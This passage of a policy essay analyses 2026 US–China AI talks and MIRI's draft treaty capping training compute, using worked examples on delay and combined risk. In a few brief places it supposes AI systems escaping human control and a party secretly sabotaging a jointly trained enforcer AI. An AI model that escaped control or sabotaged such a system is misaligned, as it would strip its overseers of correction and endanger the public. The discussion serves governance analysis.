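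The governments have not publicly settled what counts as an incident. In the same Straits Times article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The second question matters because the officials leading the dialogue handle trade, while a military emergency would involve other people, who may not take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in September 2026 to speed up their work on military crisis communications.

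The value of such a channel to its two members hardly depends on other states. It would not have warned Australia about OpenAI's agents, but Australia's absence would not make it less useful to Washington or Beijing. Australia could set up similar channels with each of them, as NATO members did with Moscow after the American–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. In a group of five states where only two developed advanced AI, seven of the ten possible pairs would include at least one developer, and those seven would gain the most from a channel.

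Human control of weapons is harder to classify. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should keep AI under human control, but does not mention military operations.

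No government wants a software error to start a war, so the promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons largely enforces itself. The temptation to break such a promise is stronger in conventional fighting, because the faster side may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and warned that commanders could come to rely on the machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A commander who approves 100 recommended strikes an hour has 36 seconds for each, and both governments could still claim that a human was involved.

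TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The two would also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement they require. Even with clear definitions, compliance would be difficult to check, because a satellite cannot show whether a person or a program gave the order to fire.

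Human control of nuclear weapons also benefits countries outside the pair. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of launching one because of an AI error. The chance of at least one such launch is then about 0.9% a year. If the United States and China removed the risk from their own forces, it would fall to about 0.7%. Each additional state that did the same would reduce it further, so these gains add up state by state instead of pair by pair. Russia could undo some of them by automating its forces, if the United States then felt that it had to respond faster. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, before China and the United States affirmed the principle in Lima.

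Sharing safety research raises fewer difficulties. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each country would gain from methods the other had already developed, and neither would need anyone else's consent. But some tests are sensitive because methods for finding a model's weaknesses also help people exploit them. The two could share how they test without sharing the results for particular models.

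The gains from such exchanges do not add up exactly, because different partners may offer the same knowledge. Suppose American testers could learn six new methods from China and three from Britain, and China already has all three of the British ones. The separate gains would total nine methods, but the Americans would learn only six from both exchanges together. Outsiders could also use whatever the United States and China published, which would make the total benefit larger than the pair's own gain.

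### What depends on everyone else

Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that no one can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. If Chinese police learn that a criminal group is planning to attack American hospitals, warning the United States helps whatever other countries do. Keeping dangerous AI tools away from such groups is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a group that cannot get help from an American or Chinese model will look for a model from another country.

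The two countries still have unusual influence because they lead in AI. If no other country could build a sufficiently dangerous model for a year, joint restrictions would protect everyone for about that long. The protection would end sooner if a company in either country published its model's weights, the files that contain the trained system, because nobody could recall the copies. Each government would therefore have to trust the other to control its companies. Bessent showed how little trust there is when he said attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models.

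A trade of chips for safety measures would link two subjects on which the countries want different things. China wants the United States to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). In return, China could promise to test its most capable models before release and let American experts see the results. Neither government has announced such a deal. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

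Even if Washington changed its mind, the two concessions would be hard to exchange. China could stop its tests at any time, but the United States could not easily take back chips it had delivered. Selling the chips in ten equal batches, each after a round of tests, would limit the American loss from a broken promise to about a tenth of the shipment. China would also have to want the chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply.

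Other countries would affect the value of this trade. American controls are weaker if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in another country, which the November rules are meant to reduce. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies also make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so their governments can strengthen or weaken the American position. Some of these governments might see better Chinese military computing as a threat, and they would face it without having agreed to the trade.

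Slowing the development of the most advanced AI would be the largest step, and the two governments are furthest from it. Trump wrote during the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He may have meant the rules on AI rather than the technology, since he has opposed most regulation. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

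If the two countries agreed to slow down, countries further behind would limit how much time they gained. Suppose the third-placed country is 12 months behind both of them. Without an agreement, the leaders would reach some dangerous capability in 18 months and the third country would reach it in 30. Slowing the leaders could therefore delay the capability by at most 12 months. Investment and researchers might also move to the third country and shorten the delay. But a country that mostly copies the leaders would slow down when they did. A limit on compute would depend on other countries in the same way.

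Washington and Beijing also disagree about how to involve other countries. A Chinese spokesman, asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global governance, said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump says the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. The disagreement matters little for an incident channel, but an agreement on pace or on misuse would eventually need a way for others to join.

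### What AI could add to the talks

No public evidence shows that either government uses AI in these talks. Officials may use it to translate documents or prepare background notes without announcing it, as other foreign ministries do.

An AI mediator could help the two governments agree on what counts as an incident. It could describe 200 imaginary cases and privately ask each government whether it would expect a notice in each. Suppose Washington says yes to 120 cases, Beijing says yes to 90, and 60 are on both lists. Those 60 would be a good first definition, and the governments could reach it without arguing over general wording. But the method would reveal some of the private answers. Washington would learn that Beijing had rejected the other 60 cases on the American list, and it would want to know why.

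After an incident, Forethought's confidential AI auditor could also read the logs of one side's AI agent and tell both sides whether a person had ordered the intrusion. This could make an honest notice more believable without exposing the rest of the company's records. But the strongest models come from the two countries in the dispute, so each might distrust an auditor built by the other, just as it would distrust a mediator. The records that one government supplies may also be incomplete.

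### AI as the enforcer of a settlement

A far more ambitious argument is that advanced AI systems could end the rivalry between great powers by finding and enforcing settlements. It begins with a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon examined in the 1990s. War harms both sides, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting, yet states still go to war.

Suppose A and B both claim territory worth 100 units. A has an 80% chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each side 10 units. On average, fighting is worth 70 to A and 10 to B. Any division that gives A between 70 and 90 units would be better for both than war.

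Fearon argues that countries fight anyway partly because they hide or exaggerate their strength. Another political scientist, Robert Powell, emphasised that they cannot commit to keeping a deal. A rising power may promise restraint, but nothing binds it once it is stronger, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. This danger is often called the Thucydides trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power.

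Within a country, courts and police make promises credible by punishing people who break them. Rival great powers have never created an institution they trusted to punish them in this way. Supporters of the argument think AI systems could fill this role. An AI system could receive military secrets from both sides and confirm only the facts a deal depended on. The two countries' systems could also inspect each other, or train a new system together and give it control of weapons under rules that neither country could change alone.

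The supporters do not expect perfect verification. A deal would only have to look better than war or falling hopelessly behind within months. They expect leaders who already relied on AI to run their armies and economies to trust such a system more easily. Small agreements could come first and gradually expand.

### Whether bargaining or enforcement is the obstacle

An older objection to such hopes is that people usually find deals harder to enforce than to negotiate. Large companies, for example, waste a great deal of effort on supervision and office politics, although almost everyone there would agree to stop if they could be sure the others would too.

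The dispute between A and B shows why the objection matters. Instead of fighting, they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, which would give A an 80% chance of getting all the territory and save each side the 10 units that war costs. But if A lost the lottery, it would still attack, because a war would be worth 70 units to it on average and accepting the result would be worth nothing. B has a 20% chance of winning the lottery and would then face a war worth 10 units to it, so the lottery is worth only 2 units to B. Fighting immediately is worth 10. B therefore refuses the lottery, although both sides know all the odds and neither has anything to hide.

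Those who think bargaining is the larger obstacle can reply that people fail to agree even when enforcement is easy, as when a couple argues for years over who washes the dishes. Countries also go to war partly because each thinks it would win, and AI could help both reach the same estimate of their strength. But AI could also help a country hide its forces as well as discover its rival's, which weakens this reply.

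Proponents of an AI enforcer can answer more directly by accepting that enforcement is the main problem and claiming that AI would solve it. The best response is that someone would have to enforce the agreement to build the enforcer. Until the joint system takes control, either side can withdraw, and the side closer to a decisive lead has more reason to. Examining a model's weights does not reliably show how it will behave, and one side could secretly sabotage a system that both had trained.

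Supporters concede much of this, and that rapid change makes promises harder to keep. They think the higher stakes would also push rivals to negotiate, but a government that feared losing everything might strike first instead. No one has tested either prediction, because systems capable of such a role do not exist.

The enforcement objection is the more convincing one for the 2026 talks. The two governments could state in a sentence that humans must approve major military operations, but neither can check that the other complies. An AI enforcer that controlled weapons would also conflict with that principle, unless the governments made an exception for it.

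Other countries would have their own reasons to object if Washington and Beijing gave a joint system control over most of the world's military power. The two might gain a great deal by avoiding war and an arms race, and other countries would also be safer from a war between them. But those countries would have to live under rules they had not helped write, and the leaders of the two powers could use the system to take whatever they wanted from everyone else.

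## A worldwide limit on computing power for AI training

The United States and China have not committed to slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Some researchers want them to lead a worldwide limit on the compute developers may use for training. Such a limit looks like the clearest example of a benefit that states cannot build up pair by pair, because one developer outside it could cause the harm all the others had agreed to avoid. But how much two states could achieve alone depends on how likely each developer is to cause that harm and how quickly others could catch up.

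### The rules in one draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, the most likely outcome is catastrophe if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. The agreement would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

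The rules depend on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the chips perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer must report it first, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
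| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, since the limits apply only to training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas inspectors can estimate how much compute a run will use.

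The limits would mean little if developers could train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared to the agreement's international staff. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Large data centres therefore need constant supervision, but a hobbyist's small cluster is a minor concern.

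Governments would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until their installation in a declared facility. To check what the chips were doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity consumption and rerun some of the declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data.

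Inspections of undeclared sites may be the weakest part of this system. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council had approved the inspection unanimously. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries use their intelligence agencies to do their own verification. Scher and colleagues expect these agencies to be able to find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

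### States that do not sign

Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective, but their draft does not need every country's consent because it gives signatories ways to stop countries that don't sign.

Signatories would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Those states could still rent chips in signatory countries under supervision, unless the signatories decided to stop this too. If a state seemed to be working towards superintelligence, signatories could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other signatories would promise not to treat such attacks as aggression. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

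MIRI argues in a separate reply to critics that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker" because a coalition that controls the chips could deter, detect and disrupt outsiders' projects. Its examples are North Korea, which faced heavy sanctions after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have repeatedly sabotaged. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, which was a serious failure for that treaty. A similar failure would defeat the purpose of a limit on AI training if a single superintelligence were enough to kill everyone.

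Even with enforcement, a weakest-link problem remains, because the outcome depends on the least careful state that the coalition cannot stop, rather than the least careful state in the world. Enforcement also puts much of the burden on outsiders. A country that never signed the agreement could lose access to chips and possibly face an attack, although it would share in any reduction of the risk.

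### When an agreement buys time

Suppose A, B and C would reach a dangerous capability in 1, 1.5 and 4 years, and whichever gets there first causes the harm.

If only A accepts a limit, B gets there first, after 1.5 years, a delay of half a year. If only B accepts one, A still gets there after one year, so there is no delay. If both accept limits, C gets there first, after 4 years. The two limits together cause a delay of three years, although their separate effects add up to only half a year.

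The gains from agreements between pairs of states do not add up, but an agreement between a single pair secures a long delay. The real gaps may be shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China halted too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The value of the three-year delay depends on how long safety researchers need to make the capability harmless. If they needed three years, the agreement between A and B would secure the whole benefit without C. If they needed 20, A and B would only postpone the harm unless they brought C in during the delay. Someone who expects safety research to take decades, as Scher and colleagues do, therefore has much more reason to insist on worldwide coverage.

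### When each developer adds a risk

Now suppose that reaching the capability does not always lead to catastrophe. A and B each have a 10% chance of causing one, and C has a 2% chance because it is less likely to build such a system. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 79.4%, so the total risk is 20.6%.

If A accepts a limit that removes its risk, the total risk falls from 20.6% to 11.8%. If B then does the same, it falls to 2%. The first limit cuts the risk by 8.8 percentage points and the second by 9.8. The gains are close to additive because A's limit reduces the danger whether or not any other state signs.

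Whether the risks are independent matters as much as their size. Suppose there is a 10% chance that present methods produce systems that escape control, whoever builds them. Then either both A and B would cause a catastrophe or neither would. The total risk would be 10% instead of 20.6%, and it would still be 10% if only one of them stopped.

| Who accepts a limit | Delay | Total risk if the risks are independent | Total risk if they share one cause |
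|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 20.6% | 10% |
| Only A | 0.5 years | 11.8% | 10% |
| Only B | none | 11.8% | 10% |
| Only C | none | 19.0% | 10% |
| A and B | 3 years | 2% | 2% |
| All three | no end | 0% | 0% |

With a shared cause, A's limit achieves nothing without B's, as in the example about time. The middle column supports partial coverage only because one developer's luck or care is independent of another's. That independence is plausible if the main danger is carelessness, such as failing to stop a criminal from misusing a model, but less plausible if the main danger is that nobody knows how to control a superhuman system.

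The size of each risk matters too. If A, B and C were each 95% likely to cause a catastrophe, stopping two of them would reduce the total risk only from 99.99% to 95%. MIRI's position is close to this case, since it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone succeeds. Someone who thinks that each developer poses a risk of a few per cent, and that the risks are mostly separate, can accept all of MIRI's arithmetic and still conclude that a limit on one or two developers is well worth having.

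These percentages also apply to a fixed period. C's 2% might be its risk over the next five years. If C kept developing AI while the others waited, its risk would grow, and an agreement that looked almost complete at the start would gradually lose its value.

### Racing and leakage

The calculations so far assume that C behaves the same way whatever A and B do. MIRI describes several reasons why it might not. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and companies inside it could secretly shift work there. Firms that escaped the costs of compliance could also undercut those that did not, giving companies elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining.

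If these changes brought C's arrival forward from 4 years to 2, the agreement between A and B would gain one year instead of three. If the changes raised C's risk from 2% to 8% in the example with independent risks, A and B would still have reduced the total from 20.6% to 8%. Their agreement would do more harm than good only if C's risk rose above 20.6%. Leakage therefore does more damage to an agreement that only gains time than to one that reduces independent risks.

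A limit that A adopts alone is less secure, because B is so close behind. If B responded by racing to exploit its lead and B's risk rose from 10% to 19%, the total would be back at 20.6%. But if B had been rushing only to keep up with A, it might slow down and take more care. If that halved B's risk to 5%, the total would fall to 6.9%.

Nobody has measured either response. Economists could track bank deposits as they moved to havens without treaties, but no government has yet imposed a training limit for developers to escape. The closest evidence is on chip smuggling. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025 despite the American restrictions. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be enough for six clusters of 100,000. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers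 rented in other countries, which American rules generally allowed at the time.

Smuggling on that scale shows that export controls can fail to stop many chips when a large country wants them. The draft would put China inside the agreement, and most of the remaining outsiders have less money and fewer contacts in the chip trade than China does. But China would then have to stop its own companies from smuggling chips, which many of them have become good at.

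### Who has the compute

News reports have put the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at 90%. That matches an older estimate from Epoch AI, which found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 82%, with 72% of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

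The first estimate describes clusters at one moment and the second adds up chips over several years, so the difference between them does not show that other countries are catching up. The Chinese share is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as minimums, because they include only systems that Epoch could verify. However, Epoch's middle estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of its total for China, which implies that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI (2026) counts worldwide. So the true combined share is probably somewhat over 80%.

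Concentration is greater among the largest models. According to Poleg's charts of Epoch's data, the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Only 32 countries have the large data centres that developers use for the most complex AI, according to Oxford University data reported by the NZ Herald. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

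Still, 18% of 17.1 million is about 3 million H100-equivalents. They are spread over many countries and companies, and most of them are probably used to run existing models. But a single cluster with 1% of them could reach the draft's 10²⁴-operation limit in about nine hours. The two leading countries could stop most frontier training by limiting themselves, but the others would still have the means to start.

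The number of chips outside the two countries is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The world's total stock has grown faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the stock kept growing at that rate and the two countries' share stayed the same, an agreement that began a year later would leave about 10 million H100-equivalents outside the two countries instead of 3 million.

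Control does not follow borders exactly, either. Epoch's database lists a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that could hold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, more than the whole world has now. An Emirati company would build it and run it with American partners. The chips would be outside the United States, but the US government could pressure the companies operating them. Five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever it is located. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, which would leave the United States and China with about 84% between them.

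### The states that can cut off supply

The supply of new chips is more concentrated than the stock of existing ones, but the United States and China do not control all of it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the specialised memory that AI chips use. If the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea refused to supply everyone else, an outsider would have to recreate the whole supply chain.

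China's difficulties suggest how long that would take. Epoch expects Huawei, a leading Chinese producer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. Most other countries would do worse.

The United States and China could halt their own training as a pair, but to keep chips from everyone else they would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The proposal therefore depends on five particular countries, rather than on two or on everyone. Losing the Netherlands could ruin the group's control over chips, but adding countries with no chip industry would contribute almost nothing to it. Taiwan's participation would need care because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without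 being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

A fixed limit on compute restricts AI less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 3.3×10²³ next year and about 10²² after a little over four years. Someone could then train it in a week on 16 chips without telling anyone.

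Progress is uneven. The same researchers attribute a 7.2-fold saving to one invention, the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another invention of that size would give inspectors little warning. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks because its developers selected their training data more carefully. Chip inspectors would never see this kind of improvement, although a smaller model does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train.

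Suppose an outsider has one-thousandth of the chips it would need today to build a dangerous system. The table shows how long it would take to close the gap under different assumptions. For growth in the outsider's chips, the table uses the 2.5-fold annual growth in worldwide sales.

| Outsider's chips | Compute needed for the same capability | Years until the outsider has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5 times a year | Falls threefold a year | 3.4 |
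| Grow 2.5 times a year | Does not change | 7.5 |
| Do not grow | Falls threefold a year | 6.3 |
| Do not grow | Falls about 1.7-fold a year (half the usual pace) | 13 |

In this example, cutting off chips roughly doubles the time, and slowing research doubles it again. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Under chip controls alone, outsiders could benefit from every method that researchers in member countries published.

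The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible partly because only about 5,000 people do this work at the leading companies. They propose interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and rewarding them for changing fields. But they acknowledge that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers, which no satellite could detect. MIRI expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to make up for it. That estimate depends on keeping the best researchers from moving there.

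A limit on training has another weakness if existing models become able to do AI research. Inspectors would then also have to check what people were using models for, which is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability, but warned that monitoring would become more difficult the longer governments waited. Models have had more than a year to improve since then.

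### Everyone, a few, or nobody

People who disagree about a compute limit often disagree about the danger it is supposed to prevent.

MIRI wants worldwide coverage because it expects one failure anywhere to be enough to cause a catastrophe. But its draft starts with the United States and China and expects their influence to help bring in later members. For the plan to work, the coalition must either recruit or stop every serious developer for as long as safety research takes.

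Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that the coordination is as difficult as people think. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei lead companies in the race while saying that AI poses a huge risk. She asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause if they talked, and why they could not persuade China's leader as well. She argues by asking questions and does not address companies that are further behind. But her argument weakens the claim that a pause is impossible because too many parties would have to agree, since fewer than ten people could currently stop most frontier training. They may still not trust one another enough to do it.

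McBride and Thierer argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) that no binding limit would work. They contend that countries cheat when their security is at stake, so a limit would hold back the United States while its rivals caught up. To check compliance, governments would need deep access to each other's models, data and code, which they would be very unlikely to grant. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials that inspectors can track, whereas the cost of training advanced AI is falling rapidly.

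The draft answers part of this, because inspectors could check most of it by watching chips, which are scarce and come from a few factories. But for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show the international staff all their code and data, which is the access McBride and Thierer expect governments to refuse. Their point about falling costs is also strong, and Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they accept it.

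McBride and Thierer's argument is stronger against a limit lasting decades than against one lasting two years. A country that wanted to cheat quickly would need a large cluster, which is the easiest kind to find. Over decades, it could wait for better algorithms and use a small one. Their argument also depends on their belief that the danger is exaggerated. Even a small loss of American leadership would outweigh the benefits of a limit that prevents little harm, but a limit that prevents a one-in-ten chance of human extinction could be worth having even if rivals sometimes break it.

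Judging by the evidence about chips, a small group of states that included the main suppliers could probably delay dangerous training by outsiders for several years. There is no comparable evidence that a limit could last for decades. A limit that long would also require nearly every country with capable researchers to enforce a ban on their work.

### What easier bargaining would change

AI could make it easier to bring many states into such an agreement. AI advisers could explain the technical rules to small foreign ministries. An AI mediator could ask each reluctant government in private what it wanted in return, such as time on supervised clusters or help with the cost of inspections. MIRI proposes offering both.

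None of this would change the table about A, B and C. If C stays outside, the delay ends when C is ready, no matter how quickly and fairly A and B agree. Easier bargaining could help only by making C more likely to join.

That improvement could still be worth more here than in a set of separate treaties. Suppose AI raises the chance of success in each of ten negotiations from 90% to 95%. If each treaty is worth 10 units by itself, the expected total rises from 90 units to 95. If instead a single benefit of 100 units requires all ten states to agree, and their decisions are independent, the chance of getting it rises from about 35% to 60%, and the expected benefit rises by about 25 units instead of 5. In practice, some governments would follow others, so the difference would probably be smaller.

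When a benefit requires every state to join, each state can block it. Suppose each of the ten would lose 2 units by joining. Paying them 20 units in total would be enough, which leaves 80 for everyone else. But each knows that the agreement fails if it refuses. If each demands 15 units, the demands total 150, more than the 100 available, and the talks fail. A mediator could find the right payments only if governments told it their true losses, and they have even more reason to exaggerate than a buyer and seller do. A penalty for staying out, like the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions, would weaken the holdouts' bargaining position without any help from AI.

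AI could help more with verification. Forethought's confidential auditor could tell foreign inspectors whether a training run had followed the rules and nothing else. Inspectors would then need less of the access that McBride and Thierer think governments will refuse, so states that trusted the auditor might accept a limit they would otherwise reject. But even a perfect audit of states A and B would provide no information about state C.

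States that haven't accepted the limit could use the same tools. Suppose two of them, C and D, each have 60% of the chips needed to build a dangerous system but distrust each other too much to share. An AI mediator that helped them agree on how to pool their chips and divide the results would create joint gains for the pair at the expense of every state that had accepted the limit.
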